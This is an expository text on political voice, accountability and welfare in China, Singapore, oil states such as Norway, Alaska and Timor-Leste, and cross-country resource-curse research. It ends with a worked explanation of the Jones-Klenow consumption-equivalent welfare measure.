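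People in China do protest, mostly over money that a particular company or local government owes them. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counted 846 protests between April and June. The Taiwanese article *中國「異見」遍地開花！* (吳, 2026) reports 948 from July to September, 44 per cent of them led by workers. Both totals were well below those of a year earlier, but censors had become much more active. Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, fell by half after a new campaign in February, so the totals cannot show whether discontent is growing. Unpaid wages are a clearer sign of economic trouble. In the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year, when migrant workers expect to be paid before going home, Freedom House recorded 60 per cent more wage protests than in the same months a year earlier.

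Zhao's theory predicts a crisis when the state breaks its promises. No crisis has occurred so far, but this is weak evidence against the theory because average incomes have kept rising. A long fall in average incomes would test it properly, and would also show whether the party has the other sources of acceptance that Perry considers.

### Elections in Singapore

Singapore's citizens can vote their government out, at least in law. The People's Action Party (PAP) has won every general election since 1959. Voting is compulsory, the ballot is secret, and even the party's opponents rarely dispute the count. On 3 May 2025 the PAP, led by the new prime minister, Lawrence Wong, won 65.6 per cent of the vote, up from 61.2 per cent in 2020. It took 87 of the 97 seats, and the Workers' Party won the other ten.

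Most members of Singapore's parliament are elected in teams. In each large constituency, a party has to put forward four or five candidates, at least one of them from an ethnic minority, and the team with the most votes takes every seat. The government introduced the system in 1988 to guarantee minorities a place in parliament. It also puts small parties at a disadvantage, because they have to find several credible candidates at once. In 2025 nobody opposed the PAP in one five-seat constituency. A committee of officials appointed by the prime minister redraws the boundaries before each election, and in 2025 it published them less than eight weeks before polling day.

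Opposition politicians face risks that their rivals do not. PAP leaders have repeatedly sued them for defamation and won large damages. J. B. Jeyaretnam, who in 1981 became the first opposition politician to win a seat after independence, went bankrupt over such damages and had to leave parliament in 2001. In February 2025 a court fined Pritam Singh, the leader of the Workers' Party, for lying to a parliamentary committee, though the fines were too small to keep him out of the election three months later.

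The government also has a lot of control over the news and public speech. Newspaper companies must issue special shares with extra votes on hiring directors and staff, and only people the government approves may hold them. The publisher of the *Straits Times*, the main newspaper, receives public money, and the state's investment company owns the national broadcaster. Since 2019 ministers have been able to order anyone to publish a correction to a statement they judge false. The person can challenge the order in court, but usually has to publish the correction first. Anyone who wants to demonstrate, even alone, needs a police permit, except in one corner of a park.

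### Homes and savings that depend on policy

Nearly four in five residents of Singapore live in flats built by the Housing and Development Board, a state agency, and about nine in ten households in those flats own their home. They pay for it largely from the Central Provident Fund, a compulsory savings scheme. Workers up to the age of 55 generally pay in 20 per cent of their wages and their employers add 17 per cent, up to a ceiling. The money belongs to the workers, but the state decides when they can withdraw it, what they can spend it on and how much interest it earns.

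This differs from a Gulf allowance because Singaporeans earn the savings through their own work, but it still ties much of a family's wealth to government decisions. Buyers get a 99-year lease, after which the flat returns to the state. In 2017 Wong, as minister for national development, warned them not to assume that the government would buy out every ageing block before its lease ended. Prices also depend on how many new flats the board builds, who may buy them and which estates it renovates.

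The PAP has used this power to win votes. Before the 1997 election the prime minister, Goh Chok Tong, told districts thinking of electing the opposition that they would go to the back of the queue for renovation. Voters still had a secret ballot, but a vote for the opposition could lower the value of their homes. The government also depends on homeowners, because letting flat prices collapse would anger most of the electorate, who could vote against it.

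### Whether Singapore's government is accountable

The 2011 election is the best evidence that Singapore's ruling People's Action Party (PAP) responds to voters. After years of complaints about immigration, crowded trains and expensive housing, its share of the vote fell to 60.1 per cent, the lowest since independence. It lost a team constituency for the first time, and two ministers lost their seats. The PAP was in no danger of losing power, but it quickly slowed the intake of foreign workers, launched about 25,000 new flats a year and cut ministers' pay by more than a third. Later it introduced universal health insurance for serious illness and extra medical subsidies for the old. Its vote rose to almost 70 per cent in 2015, though the death that year of Lee Kuan Yew, the country's founding prime minister, probably helped.

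Defenders of the system point out that large majorities are not a sign of cheating. Britain's Labour Party won 63 per cent of the seats in 2024 with 34 per cent of the vote, a much bigger distortion than Singapore's. In their view, the PAP wins because it governs well and takes even small losses seriously, and Singaporeans get the competent government they want, with an opposition to watch it, by electing the PAP in some districts and the opposition in others.

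Critics answer that people can hardly judge a party on its performance when it has so much influence over the information they use. The opposition has never governed, partly because the rules have made it hard to recruit candidates and raise money, so voters reasonably doubt that it could. The PAP also has enough seats to change the constitution on its own. The party behaved well after it lost a few seats in 2011, but nobody knows what it would do if it were about to lose office, when accountability matters most.

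Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different powers. Singaporeans can punish their government for unpopular policies, and have done so without risking prison, but they are much less able to replace it. They have much less political voice than voters in an open democracy, but far more than citizens of China or the Emirates, who cannot use a vote to punish their rulers.

### What being needed is worth

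Chinese workers have sometimes had economic leverage. In May 2010 about 1,800 workers went on strike at a Honda gearbox factory in Foshan, in southern China. Honda kept few spare parts, so within days all of its Chinese assembly plants stopped, and the strikers won pay rises of roughly a third. China has no independent unions, and its constitution has not mentioned a right to strike since 1982. The workers succeeded because Honda was losing money and could not quickly replace them.

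Builders in 2026 are in a weaker position. Construction sites accounted for 52.8 per cent of the workers' protests in the third quarter, according to 吳, mostly over unpaid wages. Builders cannot gain anything by stopping work when a developer has run out of buyers and does not need the building finished, and unemployed graduates have no work to stop. In October nine builders climbed onto the roof of an apartment block in Shantou to demand their pay. Freedom House found that threats to jump have become more common on private building sites over the past three years.

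People's economic leverage therefore rises and falls with demand for their work. The Honda workers used it to win higher wages, and the risk of unrest helped villagers get health insurance, but neither leverage nor the risk of unrest has given anyone in China a say in who governs. Officials respond to mass discontent that might become dangerous, and they can do so while imprisoning individuals who speak up.

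In Singapore, citizens have both leverage and votes, so the effects of the two are harder to separate. Foreigners are a better test because they have no vote. They make up about three in ten of the population, and the city could not do its building or cleaning without them. When 171 bus drivers from China refused to work in November 2012, in a dispute over pay and dormitories, the authorities jailed five and sent 29 home. The company did improve the drivers' living conditions. Even so, their experience was close to that of the Arabtec strikers in Dubai, because a state that can expel workers has little to fear from them, whether it relies on oil or on growth.

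### South Korea and Taiwan

In the 1970s, South Korea and Taiwan also had authoritarian governments that promised growth and delivered it, but both countries later became democracies. In June 1987, office workers joined students in huge protests in South Korean cities, which forced the military government to allow direct presidential elections. More than 3,000 strikes followed that summer, and workers won large pay rises and independent unions. Taiwan's rulers moved more gradually. They tolerated an illegal opposition party in 1986, lifted martial law in 1987, and held the first direct presidential election in 1996.

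These histories fit modernisation theory, which holds that growth leads to democracy, and they show that a people's economic importance can turn into political power. South Korea's leaders needed the factories running and the middle class on their side, and they were due to host the 1988 Olympics.

Growth alone did not bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan. Both governments depended on the United States for their security, and American officials warned the South Korean president, Chun Doo-hwan, against using the army on protesters. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue in *From Development to Democracy* (2022) that strong ruling parties in Asia allowed democracy because they expected to stay in office, or at least to survive defeat. The South Korean government's candidate won the presidency in 1987 with 37 per cent of the vote because the opposition split, and Taiwan's ruling party kept the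 presidency until 2000. China's leaders have no outside protector to satisfy, and they have studied how quickly the Soviet Communist Party lost power after it opened up.

Looking only at South Korea and Taiwan means choosing two cases that ended in democracy. China is now richer than South Korea was in 1987, and Singapore is several times richer, with an educated workforce and a large middle class, yet neither has become a democracy. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) studied 135 countries in *Modernization* and found little sign that growth makes dictatorships fall, but strong evidence that democracies survive once they are rich. No democracy in their data had collapsed at an income above Argentina's in 1975.

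South Koreans have since used the political power they gained. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Members climbed over the fences and voted the order down within hours, while crowds gathered outside. The constitutional court removed Yoon in April 2025, and two months later voters elected the opposition leader president.

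## Norway, Alaska and the cross-country evidence on oil and political voice

Norway, Alaska and Timor-Leste all pay for much of their government with oil money, and in all three places people can vote out the politicians who spend it. Oil income therefore doesn't have to remove political voice, but it could still make voice rarer or more fragile. The political resource curse is the claim that oil and mineral income makes democracy less likely or autocracy more durable. Three examples can't settle whether this is true, because someone could pick Kuwait, Qatar and Equatorial Guinea to support the claim.

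### Norway: democracy before oil

Norway's parliament, the Storting, won control over the king's ministers in 1884. Men got the vote in 1898 and women in 1913. When an American company found a giant oil field in the Norwegian part of the North Sea in 1969, the country already had independent courts, a professional civil service, strong trade unions and a population used to paying high taxes.

The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who studied how oil weakened the state in Venezuela and elsewhere, treated Norway as the exception. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu 2026) builds on her explanation. Norwegian officials could correct bad policies, settle disputes through routine procedures and limit rent-seeking (attempts to get rich through political influence). The country was also prosperous enough that its government did not badly need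 the new revenue.

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and owns large stakes in the oil fields. Since 1996 it has put its net oil income into a sovereign wealth fund, which held more than 20 trillion kroner (about $2 trillion) by late 2025. The government can withdraw money only through a budget that parliament passes. Since 2001 the main parties have followed a guideline that limits withdrawals, over time, to the fund's expected real return. They first estimated that return at 4 per cent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017.

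The guideline is not in the constitution, and a majority in the Storting could drop it at any time. The populist Progress Party won many votes by promising to spend more of the oil money on roads and hospitals. But after the party joined the government in 2013, its leader became finance minister and proposed the lower limit. The guideline has lasted because most parties, and apparently most voters, still want it.

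Norwegians also kept paying taxes. Value-added tax is 25 per cent, total tax revenue is around 40 per cent of GDP, and the fund covers only about a quarter of the government's budget. The state still needs its people to work, so they have kept their economic leverage as well as their votes. Norway is therefore a poor test of what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' money, but a better test of whether politicians in a democracy will use an enormous windfall to escape control.

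### Alaska: an annual fight over the dividend

Oil began to flow through Alaska's pipeline in 1977, and the state abolished its personal income tax in 1980. It has no general sales tax either. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Politicians may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Since 1982 the state has used some of those earnings to pay nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend.

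For more than thirty years, Alaska calculated the dividend using a formula in state law, and many Alaskans came to think they were owed it. Then the oil price collapsed, leaving the state with a deficit of more than $3 billion. In June 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money the legislature had approved for dividends. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula entitled Alaskans to the full dividend. Alaska's supreme court ruled against them in August 2017. It held that the constitution protected the fund's principal but not the dividend, which the legislature had to approve each year like any other spending and the governor could veto.

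Alaskans have fought over the dividend in elections ever since. In 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised full dividends and back payments for the years of cuts. In 2019 he tried to free up money for them by vetoing other spending, including $130 million for the state university. Opponents collected tens of thousands of signatures to recall him, and he reversed some of the spending cuts. The legislature kept setting the dividend below the formula amount. In 2025 it was $1,000, the same as the first payment in 1982 but worth only about a third as much.

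Alaska, a democracy, also cut a popular benefit when oil money ran short, and voters who replaced the governor did not get it back. But there was a public debate about whether to spend the money on cheques or schools, and Alaskans could sue, campaign and change their minds. Saudi civil servants who lost their allowances in 2016 could do none of this safely. However, Alaska's elections do not depend on Alaskans' bargaining power, because the state belongs to a much larger democracy whose constitution and courts protect the vote. Alaskans also still pay federal income tax.

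### Timor-Leste: poor, dependent on oil and democratic

Timor-Leste had none of Norway's advantages. Indonesia occupied it from 1975 to 1999, and pro-Indonesian militias destroyed much of the country as they left. It became independent in 2002, after a period of United Nations administration. Its population was under a million and very poor, and it had few trained officials. Its main income came from oil and gas under the Timor Sea.

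In 2005 Timor-Leste set up a Petroleum Fund modelled on Norway's. The law sets a sustainable yearly withdrawal of 3 per cent of the country's petroleum wealth, and the government can exceed it only after explaining to parliament why this is in the country's long-term interest. In most years since 2009, governments have given such explanations and parliament has accepted them. The fund still pays for most of the budget, but the main gas field has stopped producing and the money could run out in the 2030s.

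Voters have nevertheless changed their government several times, and losing parties have left office. Freedom House has rated the country "free" since 2018. In September 2025 parliament planned to buy a new car for each of its 65 members, for a total of about $4 million. Thousands of students protested, and police used tear gas. Members cancelled the purchase within days and later voted to abolish their lifetime pensions.

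These students lived in a state that collects little tax from its people, yet they objected to how politicians spent public money. This counts against the strict version of the tax argument, which holds that people who do not pay tax will not question how the state uses its money. Timor-Leste had other advantages, including a resistance movement with broad support, an influential Catholic Church and several rival leaders, none of whom could easily shut out the rest. Its democracy has also been shaky. Fighting within the security forces in 2006 drove about 150,000 people from their homes, and foreign peacekeepers stayed until 2012.

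Political voice did little to make people in Timor-Leste comfortable. Many children there are stunted by poor nutrition, and the government has spent oil money on expensive infrastructure of doubtful value. Omanis under Sultan Qaboos had better schools and clinics than most Timorese voters have now.

### Comparing oil states with other states

To find out what oil usually does, Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and scored each from 0 to 10 for democracy. Countries that exported more fuel, relative to GDP, were less democratic five years later than others with the same income, share of Muslims and earlier democracy score. The estimates imply that a country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 lost about 1.5 points.

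Food and farm exports had no such effect, which fits the idea that rent matters rather than raw materials as such. The result did not come only from the Gulf: when Ross controlled for everything the states of the Arabian Peninsula had in common, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent but did not disappear.

The weakness of this method is that oil states differ from other states in many ways that nobody has measured. Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil. One way around this is to compare each country only with itself, using country fixed effects. This method subtracts each country's own average, which removes anything constant about it, such as its colonial history. Ross also tried this and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

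Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, centred their criticism on that problem. They collected data going back to 1800 and followed countries as their resource income rose and fell. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found only eight in which more resource income seemed to go with less democracy. In 19 it went with more democracy, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a larger analysis of 163 countries, which also used fixed effects, an extra $1,000 of oil income per person went with a democracy score about 0.06 points higher a year later, on a scale from 0 to 100. This difference is negligible, and a resource curse would predict a lower score.

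### The takeover of oil in the 1970s

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

Until the 1960s governments also received much less of the money, because a few large Western companies controlled most of the oil outside the West and kept much of the profit. In the 1970s governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If oil protects rulers because they can spend the rent, it should have had little effect before the 1970s.

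The table shows Andersen and Ross's figures for the percentage chance per year that a country became democratic. Oil producers are countries with more than $100 of oil income per person, and major producers are those with more than $500.

| Period | Oil producers | All other countries | Major producers | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.74 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| 1981–2002 | 1.56 | 3.70 | 0.74 | 3.51 |

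Before 1980, oil made no visible difference to whether dictatorships became democratic. Afterwards, many dictatorships fell in Latin America, eastern Europe, Asia and Africa, but few of them were oil states. At the post-1980 rates of transition, a dictatorship's chance of becoming democratic within 22 years would have been about 54 per cent without major oil income and 15 per cent with it.

This also explains how Haber and Menaldo could see oil states become more democratic and find no resource curse. Oil states did move towards democracy after the 1970s, but other states moved much further. A researcher who looks only at the oil states will miss the democratic gains that oil prevented.

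With country fixed effects and a break in 1980, Andersen and Ross estimated that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered the democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. Moving the break to 1984 raised the estimate to 4.7 points. Both estimates show a decline, but they differ too much to give a precise size for it. Andersen and Ross argue that the estimated effect is too low because it averages over democracies as well as autocracies, and they think oil affects only autocracies. They also admit that they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change, since good data on it did not exist.

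Missing data may have distorted the whole dispute. Authoritarian governments publish fewer statistics, and researchers usually drop any country-year with a gap, which leaves too many democracies in the sample. According to *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (Lall 2017), studies of the resource curse lost more than 40 per cent of their observations this way. The loss was 67 per cent for the data Haber and Menaldo collected.

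Lall filled each gap several times with values predicted from the rest of the data, ran the analysis on every version and combined the results, so the final estimate reflected uncertainty about the missing values. The method works well only if the known data are a good guide to the missing data, which nobody can check directly. But when Lall applied it to several leading studies with conflicting results, the new results all indicated that oil wealth had held back democracy only since the takeovers of the 1970s.

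### Oil in autocracies and in democracies

A lower average score could mean that oil keeps dictators in power, that it destroys democracies, or both. Norway and Timor-Leste would look very lucky if oil often destroyed democracies. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, separated the two possibilities using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They classed each country in each year as either a democracy or not, and estimated

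P(democracy this year) = Λ(a − 5.13R + bD + 4.88(R × D) + other terms)

Here R is last year's income from oil, gas, coal and metals as a share of GDP, and D is 1 if the country was a democracy last year and 0 otherwise. The function Λ turns any number into a probability, and a and b are constants. The other terms include income, growth and civil war.

For an autocracy D is 0, so only the −5.13 applies. If resource income rises by 10 per cent of GDP, the odds of becoming a democracy the next year fall by about 40 per cent. For a democracy the two coefficients nearly cancel out, leaving −0.25. The same rise then lowers the odds of staying democratic by 2 or 3 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

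The effect on autocracies builds up over time. Wiens and colleagues calculated that a lasting 10 per cent rise in Saudi Arabia's resource dependence would cut its chance of being a democracy ten years later by 55 per cent. That chance was already small, so the absolute change is small too.

This study did not use country fixed effects, which in a model of this kind would have removed every country that never changed its type of government. Those countries made up half the sample and included 58 permanent autocracies, among them Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Removing them would have discarded most of the evidence that oil keeps autocracies in place. Keeping them requires assuming that unmeasured differences between countries are unrelated to how much those countries depend on resources. A standard test found no evidence against this assumption, but the assumption could still be false.

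The reassuring result about democracies is based on very little evidence from those that live almost entirely on oil. All the countries that Wiens and colleagues class as highly dependent on resources were autocracies. Norway is in their low-dependence group, with China and Egypt, because resources made up only a few per cent of its GDP on average. Timor-Leste does live almost entirely on oil, but it was only four years old when the data ended. Lall's reanalysis of other studies found that oil has made democracies less stable since 1980. Wiens and colleagues could have missed such an effect because most of the years they covered came before governments controlled the rent.

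### Whether the Middle East explains the result

The political scientists Benjamin Smith and David Waldner are not convinced that there is a general resource curse. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), they argue that the many studies reporting one do not support a single finding, because researchers define oil wealth and democracy differently and use methods that later turn out to be unreliable. They think the effect is real only in some regions, especially the Middle East.

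They also note that Britain protected the ruling families of Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and what became the Emirates, partly because of oil. Without that protection, larger neighbours might have absorbed these territories, and the data would now contain fewer small, rich monarchies. Each counts as a separate case of oil and autocracy together, although a single British policy may have produced the borders and rulers of all of them.

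Fixed effects cannot fully resolve this. They remove what is constant about the Middle East, but not whatever made the region miss the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, such as wars or American support for friendly monarchs. Andersen and Ross allowed for how democratic each country's neighbours had become, but that correction is imperfect if oil held the neighbours back too.

Oil has probably helped autocracies survive since about 1980, and studies with quite different methods agree on this. The strength of the effect outside the Middle East is much less certain. The evidence that oil brings down established democracies is weaker still, and the studies contradict each other.

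### Oil royalties and Brazilian mayors

An election can remove a ruler only if oil money does not let him win it unfairly. Bhavnani and colleagues studied this problem within one democracy, Brazil, where about 940 municipalities received royalties from offshore oil. A national formula set each municipality's payments according to the oil price, its population and lines drawn out to sea from its coast, none of which local politicians could influence. The wells lay far offshore, and companies serviced them from a single port, so money was the oil's only effect on nearly all the municipalities.

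This comes close to assigning oil income at random, which is impossible when comparing whole countries. Bhavnani and colleagues studied whether mayors won re-election in the four elections from 2000 to 2012, stopping there because a 2013 law required municipalities to spend the royalties on education and health.

Royalties helped mayors stay in office, but only in places with weak institutions, which the researchers identified by low local tax collection in 2000. Where tax collection was one standard deviation below average, a one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised the chance of re-election by 6.5 percentage points. That is a substantial gain, since only about 30 per cent of mayors were re-elected, but royalties varied so widely that the increase means roughly seventy times as much money. Where tax collection was one standard deviation above average, royalties made no significant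 difference.

Mayors in the weak municipalities hired more staff and spent more on administration, and turnout rose. Their spending on health and education increased no more than elsewhere, so voters were probably not rewarding them for better services. Bhavnani and colleagues conclude that the mayors used the money for clientelism, but direct evidence is thin. In a survey of 885 people, offers to buy votes were more common where institutions were weak and royalties high, but the estimated increase is larger than the average level of such offers in the whole sample, which is hard to believe.

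The study measures the strength of institutions by tax collection, but a town that collects plenty of tax may differ from others in several ways. It may have good auditors who catch a dishonest mayor, taxpayers who watch the mayor more closely, or simply richer and better educated voters. The researchers got a similar result using the number of local councils through which citizens oversee schools, policing and planning, but they advise caution because some of those councils may have appeared after the oil money did. The study therefore shows that oil money does more political damage in some places than in others, but not how much of the difference is due to taxation.

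### Whether taxpayers demand more

Ross's 2001 data offered some support for the tax argument. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales tended to become more democratic the following year. The link disappeared for taxes measured two or three years earlier, so any effect was short-lived. The link also may not be causal, because governments choose their taxes and people who trust their government may be more willing to pay. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who pays.

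Lucy Martin ran such an experiment in Uganda. Participants played a game in which a leader divided a sum of money between himself and a citizen, who could give up some of her own money to punish him for taking too much. For some citizens the money came from outside the game, while others received it as income and then lost part of it to a tax. Citizens were about 12 per cent more willing to punish the leader when he was spending their taxes, and the effect was larger among people with more experience of paying tax in real life. Martin explains this by loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it. On this account, people mind less when a corrupt official wastes oil money because they see it as a missed gain rather than a loss of their own income.

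Laura Paler studied 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that was about to receive oil revenue. An information campaign led some of them to see the district's budget as mainly tax money and others to see it as mainly a windfall. Paler reported in 2013 that the tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and act against the incumbent. The difference shrank when people also learned how the government had been spending the money. Secrecy may therefore be part of the reason oil governments face fewer complaints. People in an oil state may not know how much money there was to steal, while taxpayers at least know that the government has taken some of theirs.

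The best evidence from a real tax comes from Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the provincial government sent collectors door to door for a new property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Jonathan Weigel found that people in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend public meetings or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of nearly a third. Only about one household in nine paid the tax. Weigel suggests that the collectors' visits showed people that the state was capable of acting and therefore worth talking to, which would mean that being asked to pay mattered more than paying.

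Other experiments found no special effect of taxes. In work reported in 2019, Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner, Daniel Nielson and Stephen Knack asked people in Ghana and Uganda about public money from taxes, oil or foreign aid, and gave them ways to demand that officials account for it, such as signing a petition. People demanded about as much accountability whichever source they had heard about. In *Owning It*, a later work with Martin, de la Cuesta, Milner and Nielson argue that these demands depend on whether people feel the money belongs to them. Taxes tend to create that feeling, but people can have it about oil too, and those who do are more willing to hold officials to account. A feeling is harder to assign at random than a source of money, though, so people who feel they own the oil may just be people who already took more interest in politics.

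Together, the experiments suggest that paying tax makes people somewhat more demanding, and that a sense of owning public money can have much the same effect without a tax. The effects are modest, and the participants risked little by complaining. In Saudi Arabia, where the authorities have arrested critics, a person might feel robbed and still say nothing. Wanting more strongly to hold rulers to account is also no use to people without courts, elections or free newspapers to do it through.

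Alaskans had all three, and paid hardly any state taxes. In September 1999 their politicians held an advisory vote on whether the state should use some of the Permanent Fund's earnings to pay for government. Eighty-three per cent voted no, and no governor touched the dividend for the next seventeen years. Their sense of ownership made Alaskans guard the dividend much more fiercely than the rest of the budget.

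## How welfare measures rank these societies

Qatar has a higher income per person than Norway, but it ranks well below Norway on the United Nations' Human Development Index and on political rights. Other pairs also switch order depending on the measure. The table compares eleven societies, including Costa Rica, a stable democracy with a modest income and no oil.

| Society | GDP per person, 2024 | Human Development Index, 2023 | Life evaluation, 2023–2025 | Political rights (out of 40) |
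|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $150,000 | 0.946 | 6.585 | 19 |
| Qatar | $125,000 | 0.886 | not listed | 7 |
| Norway | $105,000 | 0.970 | 7.242 | 40 |
| United States | $85,000 | 0.938 | 6.816 | 34 |
| United Arab Emirates | $80,000 | 0.940 | 6.821 | 5 |
| Taiwan | $80,000 | not listed | 6.714 | 38 |
| Saudi Arabia | $70,000 | 0.900 | 6.817 | 1 |
| Kuwait | $50,000 | 0.852 | 6.543 | 7 |
| Oman | $40,000 | 0.858 | 6.197 | 6 |
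| Costa Rica | $30,000 | 0.833 | 7.439 | 38 |
| China | $25,000 | 0.797 | 6.074 | −2 |

The GDP figures are approximate World Bank and IMF estimates, adjusted for local prices and rounded to the nearest $5,000. The life evaluations come from Helliwell and colleagues, and the political rights scores come from the 2025 edition of Freedom House's survey. China's score is negative because Freedom House subtracts points when a government deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a region. The United Nations does not calculate the development index for Taiwan, but Taiwan's own statistics office calculates a value of about 0.93 using the same formula.

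Changing the measure reverses Costa Rica's position relative to more countries than it does for any other society in the table. All five Gulf monarchies are richer and score higher on human development, but Costa Ricans rate their lives higher than people in any of the four with life evaluation figures. Costa Rica came fourth in the world in the latest life evaluation ranking, the highest place any Latin American country has reached. Singapore is ahead of Norway on income but behind it on every other measure. It is also ahead of Saudi Arabia on income and human development but behind it on life evaluation. Qatar is richer than the Emirates but scores lower on human development, and Oman is poorer than Kuwait but scores slightly higher on human development.

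Some of the reversals are too small to trust. Taiwan has a higher income than Saudi Arabia but a lower life evaluation. Given sampling error, Taiwan could rank anywhere from 18th to 41st on life evaluation and Saudi Arabia from 12th to 31st, so their order could be reversed. The United Arab Emirates and the United States score almost the same on the first three measures but very differently on the fourth.

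Political rights do not consistently match any other column in the table. Norway does well on all four measures and China comes last in the table on all four, which fits the idea that freedom and welfare go together. But South Korea, a democracy with about twice China's income, has a life evaluation of 6.040, slightly below China's. Nicaragua, poor and authoritarian, scores 6.301, so Costa Rica's high score may partly reflect a general tendency among Latin Americans to rate their lives higher than their incomes would predict.

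The Human Development Index does not measure politics, and it does not count income above $75,000 per person, so Qatar gains nothing from being richer than Norway. Qatar scores below Norway mainly because of schooling. This may partly reflect the builders and drivers who went to school in Nepal or Bangladesh, since the index averages the schooling of adults living in the country.

### Income and what people consume

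GDP overstates how well people live in Qatar partly because they consume a fairly small part of it. The United Nations' regional commission for western Asia (ESCWA) publishes figures for actual individual consumption, which covers what households buy plus services the state provides to individuals, such as schooling and health care. ESCWA's *ICP country profiles* treat this figure as the measure of material well-being. The Media Line reported that Qatar ranked first among Arab countries in GDP per person but third in consumption, at 38th in the world, behind the Emirates at 24th and Kuwait at 37th.

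Even a good consumption figure leaves out how long people live, how hard they work and how unequally they share what they have. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2016) combines consumption with all three in a single number. Jones and Klenow imagine a person who will live a whole life in a given country but doesn't know in advance whether that life will be rich or poor, long or short. The country's consumption-equivalent welfare, λ, is the share of American consumption that would make this person indifferent between a life in the United States and a life in that country.

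In 2005 France's GDP per person was 67 per cent of the American level, and its consumption per person was 60 per cent. But the French lived longer, worked fewer hours and shared consumption more equally, so France reached 92 per cent of the American level on the fullest version of the welfare measure.

### The formula

Jones and Klenow used detailed household surveys for 13 countries and a simpler calculation for 152. In the simpler one, a person's expected lifetime utility in country i is

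U_i = e_i × (ū + log c_i + v(ℓ_i) − ½σ_i²)

e_i is life expectancy, and the bracket is the value of an average year. c_i is average consumption, including both private and government spending. The formula uses its logarithm, so a doubling is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. ℓ_i is the share of waking time that people spend outside paid work, and v is the value they get from it. σ_i is the standard deviation of log consumption, which measures inequality. It enters with a minus sign because someone who might turn out rich or poor loses more from being poor than they gain from being rich. The constant ū sets how much a year of life is worth. Jones and Klenow chose it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million, in line with studies of how much money people accept to take risks.

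To find λ, they multiply American consumption by λ and set American lifetime utility equal to that of country i. Rearranging gives their equation (7):

log λ_i = [(e_i − e_us)/e_us] × (ū + log c_i + v(ℓ_i) − ½σ_i²)
+ (log c_i − log c_us)
+ (v(ℓ_i) − v(ℓ_us))
− ½(σ_i² − σ_us²)

The four lines are the contributions of life expectancy, consumption, leisure and inequality. The consumption line combines the country's income relative to America's with the share of income it consumes. Separating the two shows why a country's welfare differs from its GDP.

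The table gives the results for 2007. All the middle rows are in log points, so −0.10 lowers welfare by roughly 10 per cent.

| | Norway | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (US = 100) | 112.8 | 117.1 | 58.3 |
| Life expectancy | +0.148 | +0.139 | +0.078 |
| Consumption share | −0.598 | −0.685 | −0.290 |
| Leisure | +0.019 | −0.180 | −0.118 |
| Inequality | +0.100 | 0.000 | +0.076 |
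| Welfare, λ (US = 100) | 81.0 | 56.7 | 45.2 |

Norwegians consumed only 46.4 per cent of their GDP, compared with 84.5 per cent in the United States. Multiplying Norway's income of 112.8 (United States = 100) by the ratio of those shares gives 62, so the average Norwegian consumed 62 per cent as much as the average American. Three advantages add to the logarithm of Norway's score. Life expectancy was 80.4 years in Norway and 77.8 in the United States, and this 3.3 per cent difference, multiplied by a value of a little over 4 for each year, adds nearly 0.15. Norwegians worked 780 hours a year per person (counting children and pensioners), 56 fewer than Americans, which adds 0.019. The standard deviation used to measure inequality was 0.483 in Norway and 0.658 in the United States, and half the difference of their squares adds 0.100. Together these advantages raise Norway's score from 62 to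 81.

For most countries, GDP is still a good guide to welfare. Across the 152 countries, the correlation between log welfare and log GDP per person was about 0.96. Large gaps between the two appear in countries where people die young and in countries that save much of their income.

### The penalty for saving oil money

Norway's consumption share was low because it was putting oil income into a fund whose returns later generations could spend, not because of how it is governed. If Norwegians had consumed the same share of GDP as Americans, their score would have been 147. The American Economic Association's *What are the GDP data hiding?* (2016) notes the same pattern in Qatar, which was also saving for the future. An oil exporter that saves gets a low score relative to its income, whether a parliament or an emir decides how much to save.

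In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, welfare grew faster than income. Bannister and Mourmouras (2017), in *Welfare vs. Income Convergence and Environmental Externalities*, an International Monetary Fund paper, used the same formula to follow countries from 2007 to 2014. Saudi income per person grew by 4.7 per cent a year and welfare by 7.8 per cent, a difference of 3.1 points. A rising consumption share added 2.6 points, longer lives 0.7 and lower inequality 0.1, while falling leisure subtracted 0.3. Over the seven years, the rise in the consumption share alone lifted Saudi welfare by about a fifth. King Abdullah's spending after the protests of 2011 probably helped raise that share.

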